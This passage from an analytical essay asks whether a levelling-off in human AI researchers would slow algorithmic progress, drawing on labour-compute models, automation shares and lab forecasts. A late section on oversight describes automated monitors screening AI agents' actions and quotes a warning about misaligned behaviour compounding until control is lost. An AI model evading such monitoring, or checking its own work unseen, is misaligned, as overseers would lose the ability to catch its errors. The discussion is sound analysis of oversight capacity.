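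In a second version, they replaced research compute with the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model that a lab could afford, because as models get bigger, experiments must also get bigger to reveal anything about the next model. Those experiments have become more expensive relative to researchers, and they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that neither input can replace the other at all.

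The second version seems more realistic, but it has worse data. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute each lab used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same for every lab in every year. Whitfill's later paper with Snodin and Becker assumes that training takes only a tenth of research and training compute combined, which would make research compute nine times training compute, or 27 times what the earlier paper assumed. The headcounts also include employees who don't do research, and many of the wages are guesses based on job adverts and salary websites.

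The first estimate is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is close to the value of 1 in the worked example. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, it was 1.49. The second estimate stayed near or below zero in every check.

Raw compute and people may not be strong complements. If they were, the share of labs' spending that goes to compute should have fallen as compute got cheaper, yet compute still takes most of their research budgets. But labs may spend so much on it only because each useful experiment now needs far more compute, which is an assumption of the second version.

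#### What if they are complements?

Even then, a plateau in the workforce needn't be disastrous. If experiment compute and the size of frontier training runs both triple every year, the number of frontier-sized experiments a lab can run doesn't change. If those experiments are the bottleneck, additional researchers already contribute little, and a lab loses little when it stops hiring. A plateau slows progress much only if people are the scarcer input. Labs compete fiercely for both researchers and chips, so more of either is probably useful even without more of the other.

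Mild complementarity would also take a long time to matter. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that if σ is about 0.83 and the two inputs start with equal weight, unlimited labour with fixed compute would speed up algorithmic progress at most about 30-fold. The formula is symmetrical, so the same limit applies to unlimited compute with a fixed number of researchers. If compute tripled every year, research effort would take almost nine years to reach half that limit.

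Ho and Whitfill propose settling the question with experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. A lab could do this fairly cheaply with small models. Few organisations could test whether the results carry over to frontier models, because that would cost as much as training one.

### How many people can work on a problem at once?

Doubling the number of researchers may speed up progress less than the equation implies, because research doesn't always divide into tasks that people can do at the same time. Suppose developing a new training method takes ten month-long experiments, each of which depends on the result of the one before. The work would take ten months whether ten people or a thousand were doing it.

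Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts research with ordinary production. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least make twice as many goods, but two research teams that write the same paper produce no more than one would. So more researchers help only if a lab can give them different tasks and combine what they find.

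Trammell gives two reasons why adding researchers can speed up progress only so much. Some computations have to wait for earlier ones, and only better technology, such as faster chips, can reduce the time this takes. People also have to avoid duplicating each other's work and learn from each other's results, which gets harder as a team grows. Standard growth models allow for diminishing returns to extra researchers, but they assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. In Trammell's model, the tools for dividing and coordinating work limit how fast progress can be at any given time, and better tools raise that limit.

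This limit makes a plateau in the human workforce matter less, because a lab that already has about as many researchers as it can coordinate loses little by not hiring more. The AI Futures Project assumes that doubling a coding team raises its effective size only about 1.4 times. If that held for all research labour, the effective size of a workforce growing 1.6 times a year would have grown only about 1.26 times a year. Stopping that growth would then slow algorithmic progress by about 10% instead of 17%. This adjustment may count the same effect twice, because a lab that expects new hires to duplicate existing work will already spend less on people, which lowers α.

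Human teams are probably some way below the limit. Trammell thinks ways of dividing up research have historically improved fast enough that progress was usually limited more by a lack of researchers and equipment. Trammell is mainly concerned about a future with millions of AI systems doing research, whose numbers could grow much faster than the tools for coordinating them. Nobody has measured the limit. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when adding more agents stops helping. The results might not apply directly to people, who are harder to coordinate because they can't share code and context as easily and need months or years to learn what their colleagues know.

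### Are later recruits less productive?

The equation counts every researcher equally. But labs try to hire the best people first, so they may have to accept weaker candidates as they keep growing. The effective size of the workforce would then grow more slowly than its headcount.

Suppose effective labour is headcount raised to the power of 0.8 (an invented number). A tenfold increase in headcount then raises effective labour 6.3-fold, and the last person hired adds 37% less effective labour than the last person hired before the expansion. If headcount grows 60% a year, effective labour grows 46% a year. With α at 0.33, a plateau in headcount would then slow algorithmic progress by 14% instead of 17%.

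Falling quality therefore means that progress slows less when headcount stops growing, but part of the slowdown comes earlier, while headcount is still rising. If a lab could keep growing its headcount 60% a year only by lowering its standards so far that the power fell from 0.8 to 0.5, its effective workforce would grow only 26% a year, and forecasts based on headcount would leave out this earlier slowdown.

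When a workforce stops growing, however, its average experience rises, which raises output per person. In the first section's example, 6,500 of the 16,000 people at the end of the first year, or 41%, are new. If the workforce then only replaces the 5% who leave each year, the share of newcomers falls to 5%. If a newcomer gets half as much done in the first year as an experienced colleague, output per person rises by about 22%. This one-off gain equals about five months of growth at the old rate. Senior researchers would also spend less time on interviews and training, so a lab could get more research done for a year or two after it stopped growing.

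## Will AI take over the research before human numbers level off?

AI systems will probably do most of the research tasks at the leading labs before the number of human researchers levels off, though it is less clear whether they will do nearly all of them. At Anthropic, AI already does a large part of the work, and forecasters don't expect growth in the number of human researchers to slow until sometime between about 2029 and the early 2030s. But people still choose what to work on and judge the results. If AI is slow to learn these tasks, progress could depend on people for years.

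### How much human labour can AI replace?

Imagine a project of 100 tasks that each take a person one day. If AI does 50 of them at negligible cost, the person finishes in 50 days and can complete two projects in the time that one used to take. More generally, as in METR's forecast, if AI does a share s of the tasks:

**output per person rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s)**

The table also shows how long a workforce growing 1.6 times a year, as OpenAI's staff did, would need for the same gain.

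| Share of tasks AI does | Output per person | Years of staff growth this replaces |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times | 0.6 |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.5 |
| 75% | 4 times | 2.9 |
| 90% | 10 times | 4.9 |
| 95% | 20 times | 6.4 |
| 99% | 100 times | 9.8 |

Raising the automated share of tasks from 90% to 95% doubles output, just as automating the first 50% did. At 90%, the project still takes the person ten days, and faster AI wouldn't shorten it. A lab could speed it up only by hiring more people or by automating some of the ten remaining tasks.

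The gain is smaller if people have to check what AI produces. If checking a task takes a tenth as long as doing it by hand, 90% automation raises output 5.3-fold instead of tenfold, and 100% automation raises it only tenfold.

The formula also implies that if hiring levels off, AI has to take over three eighths of the remaining human work every year to replace staff growth of 60% a year. Starting from 50%, AI's share of the work would have to reach 69% after one year, 80% after two and 88% after three.

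### How much of the research does AI do now?

Anthropic estimates that its AI model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it wants the public to see the extent to which AI is building its own successors.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work, meaning that it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. To measure this, Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 broad and narrow categories.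 Claude investigated how staff did these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

The 26% can't simply replace s in the formula, because people still supervise those tasks and Claude also saves time on others. If the tasks Claude leads took a tenth of the human time they used to, and those it collaborates on took half, output per person would be about 2.2 times what it was without AI. If collaboration saved only a fifth of the time, output would be about 1.6 times as high. These time savings are invented, and Claude may overrate its own contribution. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures.

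#### Why more code need not mean faster research

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. In the third quarter, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level, and Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September, according to Infobae's report on Anthropic's securities filing.

Kwa (2026) calculates that the eightfold increase multiplies output per researcher by about 2.8, the square root of eight, if researchers used to spend half their time coding and nothing else they do gets faster. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the multiplier falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

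AI may also write longer code to do the same thing. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If the true figure is 1.83, the gain falls to about two. Some of the new code is also barely useful, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. Kwa settles on a gain of about 2.5 and notes that some colleagues at METR disagree.

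The 45-fold figure is much harder to interpret because the estimated gain depends heavily on how well coding can substitute for other research work. For an eightfold increase, Kwa's estimate of the gain only ranges from 2.75 to 2.91 as the elasticity of substitution between them varies from 0.5 to 2. For a 45-fold increase, the same equations give anything from 3.7 to 12.

Progress also speeds up by less than the gain in output per researcher, because researchers need compute for their experiments. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a 2.8-fold gain in output per researcher makes research and development as a whole about 1.8 times faster.

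#### Has progress sped up?

Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to an estimate by METR (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and headcount. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

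METR's conclusion is stronger than the public evidence alone supports. Anthropic's benchmark index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

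If AI did cause the doubling, it may have had an effect that no lab could have matched by hiring. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that because algorithms are only one source of progress, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before to account for the doubling. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, that takes four to nine times as much labour, or perhaps ten times as much because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring would have had the same effect, because ten people don't get ten times as much done in a day as one.

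Cotra's figure is four times Kwa's, although Kwa counted only gains from coding and used data from a few months earlier. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives another reason to doubt Cotra's figure. Anthropic had a strong incentive to give its faster researchers more compute for experiments, and counting this compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but that doesn't rule out experiment compute.

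In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

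These statements are easier to reconcile than they look. The term can cover AI that only helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI can also contribute a great deal without speeding up research if it supplies only part of the extra labour a lab needs each year to maintain its pace.

#### Can AI judge what is worth doing?

AI has improved fastest on tasks with checkable answers. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and reaches up to 27 hours for public models.

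In the same evaluation, models were still well behind people in judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Labs train models by rewarding good results, which is difficult when a result takes months to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction.

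Judgement does seem to be improving. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. But people are most likely to choose badly at difficult points, so Claude might not do as well against them on ordinary decisions. Picking the next step is also easier than planning a year of research.

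### When could AI do nearly all of it?

METR's timelines model from February 2026 gives a median date of late 2032 for AI doing more than 99% of AI research and development, though the note describing the model also gives mid-2032. Kwa built it as a simpler version of the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. In the model, better algorithms and more compute steadily shrink the set of tasks that only people can do.

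In the model, AI's share of tasks follows an S-shaped curve. Each time effective compute grows by a certain factor, the share moves up one step, from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and then 99.3%. Kwa puts this factor between about 4 and 67. The model assumes that effective compute is growing 13-fold a year in January 2026. At that rate, with a factor of 17, in the middle of Kwa's range, each step takes about 13 months. Going from 50% to 99.3% would take five and a half years, until mid-2031. The model's own date is later partly because most simulations start below 50% and growth in compute slows after 2029.

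In the model, human hiring has little effect on the date of nearly full automation. The assumed eightfold increase in human labour by 2029 multiplies research output by only 1.2 to 2.1, because labour has a low weight compared with compute. A rough calculation with middle values for the other parameters suggests that if human labour had stopped growing in January 2026, nearly full automation would be delayed by about half a year.

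Kwa made several assumptions that delay automation in the model, including that AI never does quite all of the work. But the starting share of 25% to 50% was an educated guess, and Kwa assumed that research judgement becomes automatable along with coding. If judgement proves much harder to automate, the last few per cent of the work could take far longer.

### Which comes first?

Other forecasts put automation much earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours extrapolated Anthropic's figures.

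| Event | Forecast date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude leads Anthropic's internal research | mid-2027 | Todd |
| Anthropic's research is close to fully automated | plausibly end of 2027 | Todd |
| AI could replace the leading lab's coders | mid-2028 | Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project |
| Growth in human researchers slows | 2029 to early 2030s | METR's model, Todd |
| AI does over 99% of AI research | late 2032 | METR's model |

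Todd's extrapolation relies on a short period of unusually fast change. Between February and August 2026, the share of work that Claude did not lead fell from about 99% to 74%. At that pace, the share would fall by 44% a year, a little faster than the 37.5% needed to replace annual staff growth of 60%. But a task that Claude leads still takes some human time, and AI may have taken over the easiest work first.

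If AI takes over the research before human numbers level off, the hiring plateau would hardly matter. For example, if people's share of the tasks halves every year and the workforce stops growing in 2030, total human and AI labour would still double in 2031. Compute could become the limit instead. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes Anthropic's speed-up as evidence against a severe shortage of experiment compute so far, but thinks one could still develop.

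Human numbers would level off first only if automation stalled. If AI took over three quarters of research tasks by 2028 but none after that, output per person would rise fourfold, but only once. From then on, research labour would grow only as fast as the number of researchers. If that number also stopped growing in the early 2030s, algorithmic progress would slow by about a sixth in the long run, as estimated earlier, provided compute kept tripling.

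A long stall seems less likely than it did a year ago because AI's role at Anthropic has grown so quickly. It remains possible because the skills AI still lacks are the ones labs find hardest to measure and train. The answer may also differ between organisations, since universities and smaller companies have less compute to run AI agents than frontier labs do.

### Would labs still want more people?

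Partial automation can increase the demand for human researchers. When AI does half the tasks, a new recruit can spend all their time on the other half, where people are the bottleneck. With a labour weight of a third, an extra researcher adds about 26% more to research than they would without automation, and more than twice as much when AI does 90% of the tasks. This holds only for people who can do the remaining tasks, and only until AI can do those too.

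Beginners are the most exposed to automation. In April 2026 Anthropic described AI's contribution as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". Junior staff usually start with engineering tasks, such as writing experiment code and fixing bugs, and a senior researcher may now find it quicker to give these to an AI agent than to explain them to a newcomer.

There seem to be no public figures on how many junior researchers labs hire, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Young people's employment has fallen behind in the American jobs most exposed to AI, and research makes up a small share of the openings at OpenAI and Anthropic. But Anthropic's research staff has grown quickly, and fellowships for new researchers have expanded.

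If labs stop hiring beginners, they will later have fewer experienced people. No single lab has much reason to prevent this, because a competitor can hire the people it trains. The shortage would appear only after several years, and by then AI might be able to do senior work too. A lab that expects full automation by 2028 therefore has little reason to train anyone for 2032, even though it will need those people if it is wrong.

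Students face the same uncertainty, since a doctorate started in autumn 2027 will probably end after METR's median date for nearly full automation. This seems to have reduced interest in undergraduate computing, but so far it has not reduced interest in research degrees. Applications for computing doctorates rose steeply up to 2025, but those applicants decided before most of the evidence from 2026 existed, so admissions data for 2027 will be a better test.

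#### How many people does oversight need?

People may still have to oversee research after AI can do it. So far, Anthropic uses very little human time to review its agents' actions. In August 2026 one automated system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about one in 47,000, IT之家 reports. Another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, but only about 50 reach a human reviewer. At half an hour each, those 50 would take 25 hours a week, less than one full-time job. Reading all 100,000 would take about 1,250 full-time staff.

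The demand for overseers therefore depends largely on how much checking companies choose to do or governments require. One reason to do more is Anthropic's warning that, if AI builds its own successors, rare cases of misaligned behaviour could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them" (quoted by The Decoder).

Looking for dangerous actions is easier than judging whether a research result is correct and worth building on. If judging each result took people 5% of the time they once spent producing it, and AI did everything else, output per person could rise at most 20-fold, and labs would want as many good judges as they could find. Labs could avoid that limit by letting AI check its own work, but then people might not notice when the AI went wrong.

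### A shortage of people or a shortage of jobs?

The number of AI researchers could level off because labs can't find more people, or because they don't want more when AI does the work. Headcount alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart, but other data might be.

| Evidence | If people are scarce | If demand is falling |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for people with the same experience | rises | stagnates or falls |
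| Research vacancies | stay open for longer | become fewer |
| Qualified applicants per job | fall | rise |
| Hiring standards | fall | rise |
| New AI doctorates who can't find research work | remain few | become more common |

Each row needs separate figures for beginners and experienced staff because both cases can occur at once, as they roughly do in late 2026. Labs pay very large sums for people who have trained frontier models, while fellowships reject most of their applicants. Average pay could rise in such a market just because labs stopped hiring beginners.

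Demand for human researchers could also fall because labs run out of money, as it did in American physics after 1970. Spending on compute would help distinguish this from automation, because a lab that replaces people with AI will probably keep buying chips, whereas one whose investors have lost confidence will cut both staff and chips.

The reason human researcher numbers level off matters for forecasts and policy. If people are scarce, training more of them would speed up research. If AI has replaced them, total research labour may still be growing quickly, and extra graduates would mostly compete for a shrinking number of jobs. If money has run out, progress would slow more than in the other two cases, because compute would stop growing too. Labs already hold most of the data needed to tell which is happening. Anthropic reports its total pay and Claude's share of its research, and could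 also report how many researchers it hires at each level of experience and how many people apply.
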